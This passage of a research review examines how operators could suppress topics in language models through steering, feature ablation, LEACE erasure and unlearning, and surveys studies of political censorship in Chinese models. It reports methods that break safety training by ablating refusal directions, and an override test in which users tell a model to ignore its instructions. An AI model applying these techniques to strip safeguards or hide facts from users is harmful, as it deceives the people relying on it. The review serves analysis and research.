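Later methods try to fix both problems. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the on-off switch with an intervention that gets stronger as unwanted content becomes easier to detect. In the paper's tests, this reduced toxic language more than Lee and colleagues' method did and preserved more of the models' other abilities. Fereidouni and colleagues go further, choosing whether to intervene separately for each number in the hidden state at each step of the answer.

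Conditional refusal works much like a filter placed inside the model. It detects a subject and triggers a refusal, but leaves the model's knowledge of the subject intact. To suppress the concept itself, an operator has to interfere with the information the model uses to answer.

### Switching off features

A sparse autoencoder gives the operator finer control. It is a small, separate network trained to rewrite a model's hidden states as combinations of features from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active for any one token. Some correspond to things people can recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice. If feature 7 has strength f₇ and direction d₇, the operator can switch it off by subtracting f₇d₇ from the hidden state and leaving the rest unchanged.

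The operator first has to find the right features. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, ran an autoencoder on texts that showed a behaviour and on neutral texts, and picked the features whose average strength differed most. They added up those features' directions and steered Llama-3.1-8B along the result, which made it produce less toxic language. Steering a random half of the tokens gave over 95% of the reduction from steering all of them, and the text was less repetitive and more natural. Across two models and three tasks, steering only some of the tokens beat a carefully written instruction in five of six cases.

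Results are much worse for narrower targets. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of making Gemma models include a specific concept in their answers, scoring each from 0 to 2. Steering with autoencoder features scored 0.14 to 0.19, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for a plain difference of averages and 0.61 to 0.89 for directions trained for the purpose. These figures are for adding a concept, and suppressing one may be easier. Still, a feature with a promising label may do very little when an operator turns it up or down.

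One difficulty is that a concept can be spread over several features. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a possible reason for irregularities in its results. The researchers used an autoencoder with 131,072 features to clean up ordinary steering directions, keeping the features that best separated two sets of texts and setting the others to zero. Before the cleaning, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards six complex behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, changed 2–38% of answers in the intended way. With the best setting for each behaviour, cleaning raised the range to 10–46%, though refusal didn't improve.

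An operator also needs an autoencoder trained on the right layer of the right model. Even a good autoencoder reproduces hidden states imperfectly. The method adds the reconstruction error back in, and that error can still contain traces of a concept after every feature labelled for it is turned off.

### Erasure with a guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof that the concept has been removed. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves removal in a limited sense. Its method makes the smallest change to the hidden states that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. Most probes are linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

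The formula extends ordinary ablation:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The method first subtracts μ, the average hidden state, so that it measures the concept relative to that average instead of zero. W then rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part in which texts about the concept differ on average from other texts, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale. Subtracting the result from the original hidden state leaves both kinds of text with the same average. Belrose and colleagues prove that when these averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that ignores the hidden state. If the hidden states already vary equally in every direction and average zero, W changes nothing and the formula reduces to the ablation of v at α = 1.

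An operator needs labelled examples and some matrix arithmetic, but no retraining. For a concept that a text either has or lacks, the method removes at most one direction after rescaling. This changes the model's representations little, but it can leave the concept detectable. For example, if texts about the strike fall into two equal groups, with factory workers at +1 along some direction and railway workers at −1, and all other texts sit at 0, then texts about the strike and other texts both average 0, so the method removes nothing. Checking whether a text is far from 0 would still identify every text about the strike. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so they may be able to use information that is unavailable to a linear classifier.

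Ordinary steering has the same weakness. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernelized Activation Steering* that two sets of hidden states can have different shapes but the same average, so the difference between their averages is zero. If the target behaviour forms two clusters, a single direction can push hidden states into the empty space between them. Their alternative moves each hidden state towards nearby examples of the desired behaviour and away from nearby examples of the undesired one. It matched or beat standard methods at breaking safety training, but the operator has to compare each hidden state with a set of stored examples.

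The guarantee also covers a data set as a whole and may fail within parts of it, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains. An operator could make the strike undetectable across all conversations but leave it easy to detect among questions about labour history. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, warns in *oracle leace* that a variant using the correct label of every text can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers.

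Belrose and colleagues' theorem also covers only what someone can read from the hidden states, so an operator still has to test whether the model stops mentioning the strike.

### Unlearning, or never learning

Unlearning aims to remove a piece of knowledge from a model permanently by changing its weights through further training. It needs examples of what to forget and what to keep, and enough computing power to retrain. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) notes that people can often recover the knowledge with clever prompts or a little retraining.

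Suslik and colleagues trace part of the difficulty of removing a concept to the model's embeddings, the numbers it looks up for each token before the first layer. A method that edits only the later layers leaves a word's original associations in place. Their method splits the embeddings into simpler components and removes those linked to the concept. When they added this step to existing unlearning methods, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B lost more of the target concept and less of everything else.

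Coherence fell slightly, mostly on tokens that belong only to the concept. That would suit a censor who wants to remove a rare name. It would work less well for "June 4", because the same tokens appear in many other dates, and trouble with those dates would make the model less useful.

An operator can also try to keep the concept out from the start. The clearest recent argument for this is in *Pristine Models* (2026), a paper on image generators. It argues that editing a finished model requires separating a concept from everything the model learned alongside it, and proposes keeping unsafe concepts separate during the original training. It also describes a language-model project that steers chosen concepts into removable modules as the model learns. In the paper's tests on images, a similar strategy isolated unsafe knowledge less well than the paper's own method.

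Filtering the training data, if it works, removes a subject most completely, because the model has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. It is also the least flexible option, because the operator has to know the forbidden subjects before training begins. Adding one later means training again or using another method. A chatbot that searches the web can still retrieve pages about a filtered subject.

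### Direct tests of suppression

Wu and colleagues compared suppression in Gemma models with the simplest alternative, a system prompt telling the same models to avoid the concept. For each concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", they trained a direction on 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. They then subtracted that direction while the models answered requests that another model had rewritten to bring up the concept.

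A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for avoiding the concept, doing what the user asked, and fluency. The suppression score is the harmonic mean of these marks, an average that falls sharply if any one of them is low. The written instruction scored best in all six comparisons, across four model sizes.

In a second test, the user told the model to ignore its instructions. This test used 20 simple rules about the form of an answer, which a program could check. The results for the two largest models were:

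| Condition | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, written instruction | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Ordinary test, steering | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| User tries to override, written instruction | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| User tries to override, steering | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The two tests used different targets, so results can be compared only within each test. The instruction worked better than steering when the user cooperated but much worse when the user resisted, and it failed more badly in the larger model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger model being better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to disregard the ban.

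Placing the ban after the user's message, so that the model processed it last, lowered the scores against this attack even further. It helped about as much as steering against a different attack, in which the user fills the prompt with examples of the ban being broken. But models given the ban in this position tended to repeat its text to the user, which steering avoids because a direction is a list of numbers and contains no text.

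These results are the most relevant to a censor because the experiment suppressed concepts and did not restore them. They support a modest advantage for suppression inside the model when users push back, but they fall far short of showing that a government could hide an event. Apple trees and rules about an answer's form have no anniversaries or euphemisms that a censor would also need to suppress, and no one in the experiment was trying to work out the missing facts from related ones. The single score also does not distinguish between points steering lost by letting the concept through and points it lost by making the answer worse. An operator could use an instruction and steering together.

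### What can be steered, and what else breaks

Steering works much better for some targets than for others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with prompting the model to behave that way. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a general disposition but has trouble supplying specific knowledge.

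This result doesn't settle how well topic suppression would work, because topic suppression takes knowledge away. It does suggest that a censor would find it easier to make a model more deferential to authority in general than to control exactly what it asserts about one event. It may also be hard to tell in advance which targets will work. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the two averages had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (r = −0.045), so an operator can't use that distance to predict whether a newly computed direction will work.

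Steering also made the answers much less relevant and coherent. Across all trials, their average relevance to the question fell to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and average coherence fell to 49.3 from about 88. This damage grew steadily with steering strength, but the target behaviour usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested how far models can be steered without losing more than a fixed amount of ability. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to increase and to decrease each of seven behaviours, which made 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three standard tests within the limit, then checked that choice on new questions.

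With a limit of one percentage point, no amount of steering was acceptable in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed the second check. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Raising the limit to five points helped only slightly, with 43 of 56 passing. The low pass rate under the strictest limit is partly statistical, since a test with a limited number of questions can't easily rule out a one-point loss. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect on the behaviours, so the results depended on finding the right direction. The best layers varied between models, and an operator who updates a model would have to search again.

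Steering that passed the three tests could still harm the model in other ways. At the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The exact figure is uncertain because Raj used only 64 of its questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. An operator who checked only general knowledge would have missed the drop. In one model, some steered answers never ended.

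Raj's results for refusal also suggest that Cyberey and Evans's near-total refusals may have depended partly on how strongly they steered. In Raj's multiple-choice tests, steering generally moved behaviour as intended. But when the models wrote freely, adding the refusal direction within the three-point limit on lost ability didn't make them refuse more. Their average refusal score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with it. Cyberey and Evans set no such limit and scaled their direction to produce the strongest refusal they could expect. The two studies also built their directions from different material, so strength may not explain the whole gap. An operator who wants steering to go unnoticed in the model's other work may have to steer too weakly to restrict the model much.

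## What has been measured in models under state censorship rules

Chinese companies already censor their models. The rules they work under are public and show what a state censor wants from a model. Several research groups have measured what the models do.

### What Chinese rules require

Since 15 August 2023, public chatbots in China have had to comply with a regulation called the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with obscenity, ethnic hatred and false information. Because the article lists categories of content rather than specific events, each company has to decide how to handle the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 4 June 1989.

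A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or sending it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it to the authorities. The regulation therefore requires changes to the model's weights as well as blocks outside the model. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. According to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

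The regulator also checks compliance. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign against AI abuses that ran from April to July 2025. Officials reported afterwards that BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and that other companies had become more accurate at blocking political and pornographic content.

The detailed tests are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard is formally recommended but meant to support registration and testing, so a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it.

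| What the assessor checks | Threshold | Part of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content | Main text |
| The model's own answers | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks | Main text |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused | Appendix |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Appendix |
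| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Appendix |

The appendix offers reference methods for assessment, so its figures are closer to guidance than to law.

The 90% test applies to the model's unprocessed output, so a company can't pass it by putting a strict filter around an uncensored model. This gives Chinese developers a reason to train censorship into the weights even though their filters would catch much of the same material. The standard leaves the choice of technique fairly open. It suggests further training on risky questions and mentions unlearning only as a remedy for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). A company that steered hidden states could arguably count the result as the model's own output.

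The two refusal tests create opposing incentives. The questions that a model should answer have to include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused everything about Chinese politics would fail. A model has to say something about these subjects without harming the national image, and a slanted answer is the easiest way to do both. The standard may therefore have encouraged the shift from refusals to slanted answers in newer Qwen models, although nobody has shown that it caused the shift.

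### Whether the rules cover published weights

Neither document mentions companies that publish a model's weights for download. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including services that other programs use through an API. They exempt companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the public there. Under this wording, uploading model weights to a foreign website isn't obviously a service. Pan and Xu interpret the regulation more broadly, as requiring approval for every Chinese model before release.

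The difference may matter little in practice. A company that runs a chatbot in China has to censor the model behind it, and making a second, uncensored version for publication would cost extra and risk trouble. The 2025 standard requires services that run on a user's own device to check generated text against a keyword library and to update the library when the device goes online. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get this library.

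### Refusals and false answers in nine models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each question asked for information about a person, event, law or organisation. They asked most models each question 100 times, always in separate conversations.

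When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. To detect refusals, they looked for short replies with phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This method matched human judgement more than 90% of the time, but it can't distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that never learned it.

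The results for false answers were less clear. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan's 8% was within the GPT range, but it refused most of the questions and so had fewer chances to get them wrong. In Pan and Xu's supplementary analysis, BaiChuan and ChatGLM were only two or three percentage points less accurate than GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

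Some false answers disputed the question. One Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main facts, as when a model described internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall. A few were invented, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such an answer may be a trained evasion, or the model's training data may have included too little text about Liu.

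The refusals were concentrated in particular subjects. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders or historical events. There were also some odd mistakes, such as DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu think nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have caused this refusal.

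### What DeepSeek reasons and what it answers

Qiu and colleagues looked for subjects that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in its visible reasoning but left out of its final answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have deleted. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's official API to ask the model in Chinese to comment on each topic.

The service blocked only 12 topics outright, returning the error "Content Exists Risk" for four and an empty reply for eight. For another 72 topics, or 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with any of 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui. These omissions were most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and none occurred on technology or the environment.

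These 72 cases are good evidence that the model had processed the subject and that something then kept it out of the answer. Training could have done this, or software running between the reasoning and the answer. The measure is also crude, because it counts a stock apology the same as a change of subject and misses answers that repeat the topic's name and then follow the official line.

To find subtler omissions, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. On specific events, R1's answers often lacked words that V3 had used, such as "transparency". On broader issues, R1 more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

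This is weaker evidence than the 72 missing subjects. Words such as "dimension", "objective" and "core" were also missing from R1's answers, and a model might use them just because it was given someone's notes to comment on. V3 also comes from the same company as R1, so it may leave out some of the same things. The comparison also fails if censorship has already shaped the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suspect this happened on historical topics, where about a quarter of the questions triggered censorship but the real and reconstructed answers were very similar.

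### Screening many models at once

Frank tested whether censorship was common across the industry by screening 46 models from 28 developers. Each model received 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 32 matched questions about other countries. The result for each model is the difference between its censorship rates on the two sets, in percentage points. Eight models returned too many errors to use.

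Four of the other 38 models had a difference of more than 20 points: 74 for both Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 38 for Amazon's Nova, and 21 for a model from the Chinese company Meituan. DeepSeek V3.1 and models from Tencent, the American company Writer and the Korean company Upstage scored between 10 and 20. Another 29, including the leading American models, were within 10 points of zero. Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air scored −10, meaning it censored slightly more on the matched questions.

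Strong censorship was therefore far from universal among Chinese models, at least on these questions. The results may understate the censorship, though, because several of Alibaba's hosted Qwen models returned too many errors to score, and Frank suspects that filters may have caused the errors.

The screen can be unreliable when it uses few questions. Frank first tried it with eight questions per set, so a single changed answer moved the result by 12.5 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 88 in that version and 9 in the full one. ERNIE went from −50 to 74, so both the direction and the size of its first result were wrong. Amazon Nova's result held in the larger test. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may explain it, but didn't test this.

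Newer results come from *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, which Ozerov published in October 2026 for the testing company Vals AI. Ozerov put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models and scored the answers from −1 to +1, with higher scores for answers that agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government favourably or supported government authority in general.

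Some Chinese models criticised the government openly. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academics. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. Ozerov also found slant in ordinary tasks, where some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, added official wording that implies Taiwan is part of China.

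Ozerov's scale measures opinion as well as censorship, so a model can score above zero by defending a policy without hiding any facts about it. The score also depends on how readers of the results treat refusals. They can score a refusal as 0, score it as +1 or leave it out, so a model that refuses every question can appear neutral or as pro-China as the scale allows.

### Why the numbers disagree

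DeepSeek appears in all of these studies, and its results vary widely.

| Study | DeepSeek model | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 2025 version, through the API | 145, in Chinese | Refusals | About 36% |
| Qiu and colleagues | R1, through the API | 646 topics, in Chinese | Errors and blank replies | 1.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | R1, through the API | 646 topics, in Chinese | Answers with none of the topic's words | 11% |
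| Frank | V3.1, hosted | 32, plus 32 matched | Difference in censorship | 10–20 points |
| Frank | V3-0324, hosted | 32, plus 32 matched | Difference in censorship | −3 points |
| Frank | Small R1 model, run locally | 32, in Chinese | Party framing | 78% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between the first two studies. Pan and Xu asked about named dissidents, banned groups and crackdowns. Qiu and colleagues asked for comments on social issues, and their 646 topics included 103 on the pandemic and public health and 59 on the economy and labour. Censors had deleted articles on all of these topics, but a model can comment on the economy without mentioning the part the censors objected to.

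Measured censorship also varies between versions of a model. Qiu and colleagues tested the full R1 and found far less censorship than an earlier study, which covered similar topics but used smaller models that imitate R1. They suggest that the smaller models may be more restricted. In Frank's screen, two versions of DeepSeek V3 got noticeably different scores, so a result for "DeepSeek" may not apply to the next release.

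Qwen3-8B scored 74 in Frank's screen, but it refused at most a quarter of the questions when Frank ran it locally. The screen evidently counted more than plain refusals as censorship, or the hosted copy behaved differently from the local one.

Judging slant also requires someone to decide what a fair answer would be. Frank had two people rate the same answers and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 1.0 on refusals, 0.79 on propaganda and 0.40 on evasion. AI judges flagged political evasion two to three times as often as people did. Many of these studies rely on automated judges or word counts, so their figures for refusals are more reliable than those for evasion.

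Most of the studies found more censorship in Chinese than in English. Ozerov found that answers in simplified Chinese were more favourable to China for most models, with a much larger gap in Chinese models than in American ones. Answers in traditional Chinese, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, were slightly less favourable than those in simplified Chinese. Reporters Without Borders, however, found that changing the language did not get around censorship in Chinese chatbots. Its test was much smaller, with just over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. It also tested chatbots as the public uses them, where a filter may block a subject in every language even when the model would have answered in English.

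Ozerov also found that telling a model that a US company was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software seemed to have a similar effect. Restricting models to yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the test expected. A single score for a model therefore leaves out a good deal of variation. A model that adjusts its answers to where it appears to be in use could also seem less censored to a foreign tester than to a user in China.

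### Censored text or deliberate restriction

A model can repeat a government's views without anyone telling it to. Waight and colleagues traced how this happens, starting with CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models. They searched its Chinese-language portion for long passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of that portion and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

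Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across the web, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the state's text.

Commercial models also seem to have trained on state media. When researchers gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. They did so at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

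The group's experiment with Llama 2, in which extra training on state news made the model more favourable to the government, also compared different kinds of text. Ordinary Chinese web pages and state-controlled news that the government hadn't scripted both shifted the answers somewhat, but scripted articles on the same subjects and dates had the largest effect. This is strong evidence that the state's wording has an effect beyond that of the general outlook of people who write in Chinese. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text beforehand, and a model with more Chinese training might shift less.

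The same pattern appears in models that no Chinese regulator controls. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered political questions about China, including questions from real users, more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov reports the same difference for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. A Chinese model's more favourable answers in Chinese may therefore come from its training text rather than from anything its developer did.

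Pan and Xu offer two arguments that training text can't explain everything they found. The first is that the language made much less difference than the developer's country. Chinese models refused far more than American ones even in English, where they should have plenty of uncensored text to draw on. This is a strong argument about refusals, although developers in the two countries may also train on different English text.

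The second argument concerns 30 of the 145 questions, on subjects that people can discuss in China within limits, such as Xi Jinping or the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese models refused these much less often than the rest, so technical weakness is unlikely to explain their refusals. The result is weaker evidence against censored training text as the cause. State censorship removes text about dissidents but leaves plenty about leaders, so a model trained on what remains would also do worst on the sensitive questions.

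The ChatGLM version in the study came out before the 2023 regulation took effect, and it refused least of the four Chinese models. This may be a further sign that regulation increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and one model isn't enough to tell. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

The best evidence of deliberate restriction comes from models whose omissions and refusals can't be explained by missing knowledge. R1's reasoning mentioned subjects that its answers left out. In Frank's tests, Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused Chinese-language questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong. However, refusing in only one language doesn't prove political censorship, because Microsoft's Phi-4 did it too, and its refusals depended on tone.

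The large differences in refusal rates are probably mostly deliberate, but it is much harder to tell whether slanted answers are deliberate or an accident of the training data. The 2025 standard makes this harder still, because companies that follow it reject data sources with too much forbidden content and filter the rest, deliberately creating gaps that might otherwise look accidental.

### Other governments

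China is the best-studied case, but state media in other countries also affects American models. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, which makes it easier to connect what a model says in that language with one country's media. They found that ChatGPT and Claude described governments more favourably in the languages of countries where the state has more control over the media.

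This result is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could contribute to it. It fits the mechanism that the researchers traced in China, which makes their explanation more plausible. Because it concerns influence that reaches foreign models through the web, it can't show how a model would behave if one of these governments regulated its developer, as China does. It is therefore weak evidence about models built in Russia or other countries with tightly controlled media.

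The Oversight Board found that models refuse more requests to criticise countries with restrictive speech laws, which suggests another way a government's restrictions might spread. State media in the training data might make a model more favourable to a government, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would refuse to write a critical poem. Cautious safety training or a company's wish to avoid trouble in those countries might explain the refusals.

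Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. They warn that governments now have a reason to influence models deliberately by publishing text for them to learn from. Governments could do this without access to the model or cooperation from its developer.

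## How trained censorship works inside open models

Open weights let researchers look inside a censored model for the point where a question turns into a refusal or a slanted answer. Nearly all of this research tries to understand or remove trained censorship, so most of it is only indirect evidence about topic suppression. It still matters to a would-be censor because it shows how closely a model's knowledge of a subject is tied to its tendency to withhold it.

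### Detection, policy, answer

Frank describes trained censorship as three steps. In the first, detection, a question about Tiananmen produces hidden states in the model that differ from those for an ordinary history question. A policy learned in later training then determines whether the model refuses, repeats the official account or answers normally. Finally, the model writes an answer that follows the policy.

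On this account, censorship training leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes when the model expresses it. The best evidence is that GLM-Z1 refused questions in Chinese that it had answered accurately in English, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the refusals. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, rarely refused sensitive questions even though its hidden states distinguish them from neutral ones. It refused none in English and 6.2% in Chinese. Frank concludes that Yi never learned a policy for these questions, but that conclusion rests on refusals alone, and Yi wasn't among the nine models whose answers Frank scored for slant.

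The three steps summarise how models behave in experiments. Frank accepts that some other internal organisation could produce the same results.

### Why perfect accuracy proves nothing

The evidence for detection comes from probes and is easy to overrate. Suppose a probe must separate two questions with hidden states (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The weights (1, −1, 0) give them scores of 1 and −1, which separates them perfectly. If someone swaps the labels, the weights (−1, 1, 0) work just as well. Frank's probe had 4,096 numbers for each of 48 questions, so it could fit arbitrary labels in the same way. This is why it also scored 100% on food versus technology and on shuffled labels.

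Testing the probe on a subject left out of its training is more informative, because random labels contain no pattern that would carry over to a new subject. The probe trained on the real labels did work on the new subject, so the model's internal representations of questions about Tibet, Xinjiang and Tiananmen have something in common.

The exact scores on that test are less certain, because it had only a handful of questions per subject and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged 78.8% across the middle layers.

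Frank matched each sensitive question with one about a subject unrelated to the Communist Party, and the published matches are mostly about events outside China. A probe could therefore do well on a new subject just by detecting that it concerns China. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has no known Chinese political censorship, scored 99% on the same test. The probes show that models represent these subjects in a shared way, but a model can do that without being censored.

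### Removing the political direction

To find evidence of a policy, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the answers change. Frank computed a political direction from the difference between sensitive and neutral questions, then ablated it in four models. According to the paper, this removed the censorship from GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a small model that imitates DeepSeek-R1, and let those three answer accurately.

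Human raters judged 15 of the three models' 32 answers accurate (46.9%) before the ablation and 17 of 32 (53.1%) after it. Evasive answers fell from six to four. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The models also had little censorship to remove, since they refused only 4–10% of a separate set of 48 questions even without ablation.

Qwen3-8B refused more often, and ablation led to the Pearl Harbor answers described earlier. The model also substituted Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign of the 1950s. Frank reports that 72% of its answers gave a wrong event or date, but the paper's breakdown supports only 59%. The total reaches about 72% only by adding the 14% that lost the topic and offered generalities.

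The effect depended heavily on which questions were used to compute the direction. A direction computed from Tiananmen questions alone cut Qwen3-8B's refusals of such questions from about 100% to zero. A direction computed from questions on eight subjects cut refusals across 72 questions only from 23.6% to about 18%, a drop of about four refusals. Directions unrelated to politics, such as one for formality, changed the number of refusals by up to two.

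The Tiananmen result calls for some caution because Frank used four of the eight test questions to choose the ablation strength. Frank repeated the test with separate questions, but the model refused none of them even without ablation, so the repeat could not show whether ablation removes refusals. *How Alignment Routes*, Frank's follow-up study, provides better evidence. Subtracting a political direction from Qwen3-8B's hidden states reduced refusals of eight Tiananmen questions from 100% to zero as the strength of the subtraction increased.

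If topic suppression works the same way, a censor would need more than one direction, perhaps one for each forbidden subject. A direction computed for one model is also unlikely to work in another. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals fell from five to four out of 48.

### What the lost knowledge says about topic suppression

Qwen3-8B's wrong answers are the closest these experiments come to showing a model lose knowledge of a forbidden event, but the intervention reversed the signal instead of removing it. Removing it would require a strength of α = 1. Frank used α = 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, and at α = 20 the reversed signal is 19 times as strong as the original. The published percentages pool all of these settings, so they don't show what happens when the signal is absent.

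Frank instead argues that the wrong answers occur because the political direction in Qwen3-8B carries facts about the event as well as a cue to censor it. Removing the cue therefore also removes the knowledge that Tiananmen is in China and that students were involved. In support of this, when Frank ablated the direction for refusing harmful requests in the same model, none of the 48 answers described the wrong event. A strong intervention alone therefore doesn't make the model confuse Beijing with Hawaii.

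The paper describes ablating the safety direction as effective against Qwen3-8B's political censorship, but 35% of the answers were still refusals, another 23% were evasive and none were fully accurate.

*How Alignment Routes* seems to contradict the account of lost knowledge. When Frank strongly subtracted the political direction from Qwen3-8B in that study, the AI judges mostly classed the results as direct factual answers. The two interventions were not identical, which may explain the difference. The judges also had to choose from refusal, evasion, slant, factual answer, harmful guidance and incoherence. None of these labels fits a fluent description of the wrong event well, so a judge might have called such an answer factual. Frank treats these finer labels as exploratory and relies only on the distinction between refusing and answering.

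The wrong answers show that an operator can prevent accurate answers on a topic without retraining the model or making it refuse, but may have little control over what the model says instead. Answering a question about June 1989 with Pearl Harbor doesn't give the official account, and anyone who knows a little history will notice the mistake. Frank's breakdown covers only sensitive questions, so it can't show whether the same intervention would also spoil answers about the rest of Chinese history.

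None of these studies ran a fairer test, which would be to compute a direction by comparing questions about Tiananmen with questions about other events in modern China, remove it at α = 1, and check how accurately the model could still answer questions about Tiananmen and the other events.

### The components behind a refusal

*How Alignment Routes* examines more closely how detection leads to refusal. It focuses on attention heads, units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

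The main experiment uses pairs of similar questions, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" The model first writes a short answer to the harmless question. Frank then measures how much less likely the model is to produce those same words after the sensitive question. Next, Frank replaces one attention head's output on the Tiananmen question with its output on the Berlin question. If that head helps trigger the refusal, the difference in likelihood should shrink, and the reverse swap should make the answer about the Berlin Wall less likely.

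After a wider screening, Frank tried this with ten heads, and one in layer 17 had the strongest combined effect. The swaps changed the probability of the ordinary answer by 1.13% of the gap in one direction and 0.34% in the other. These effects are tiny, but none of 10,000 randomised comparisons matched them. The measure may partly explain their small size. Words about Berlin would be unlikely after a question about Beijing even in an uncensored model, so much of the gap may be unrelated to refusal.

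Frank calls this head a gate. It adds less than 1% to the model's final preference for refusing and ranks 292nd by contribution, so a search for the heads that contribute most would miss it. But when Frank switched it off, five of six later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, contributed less to refusal. In a small check, switching off the gate weakened the amplifiers by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

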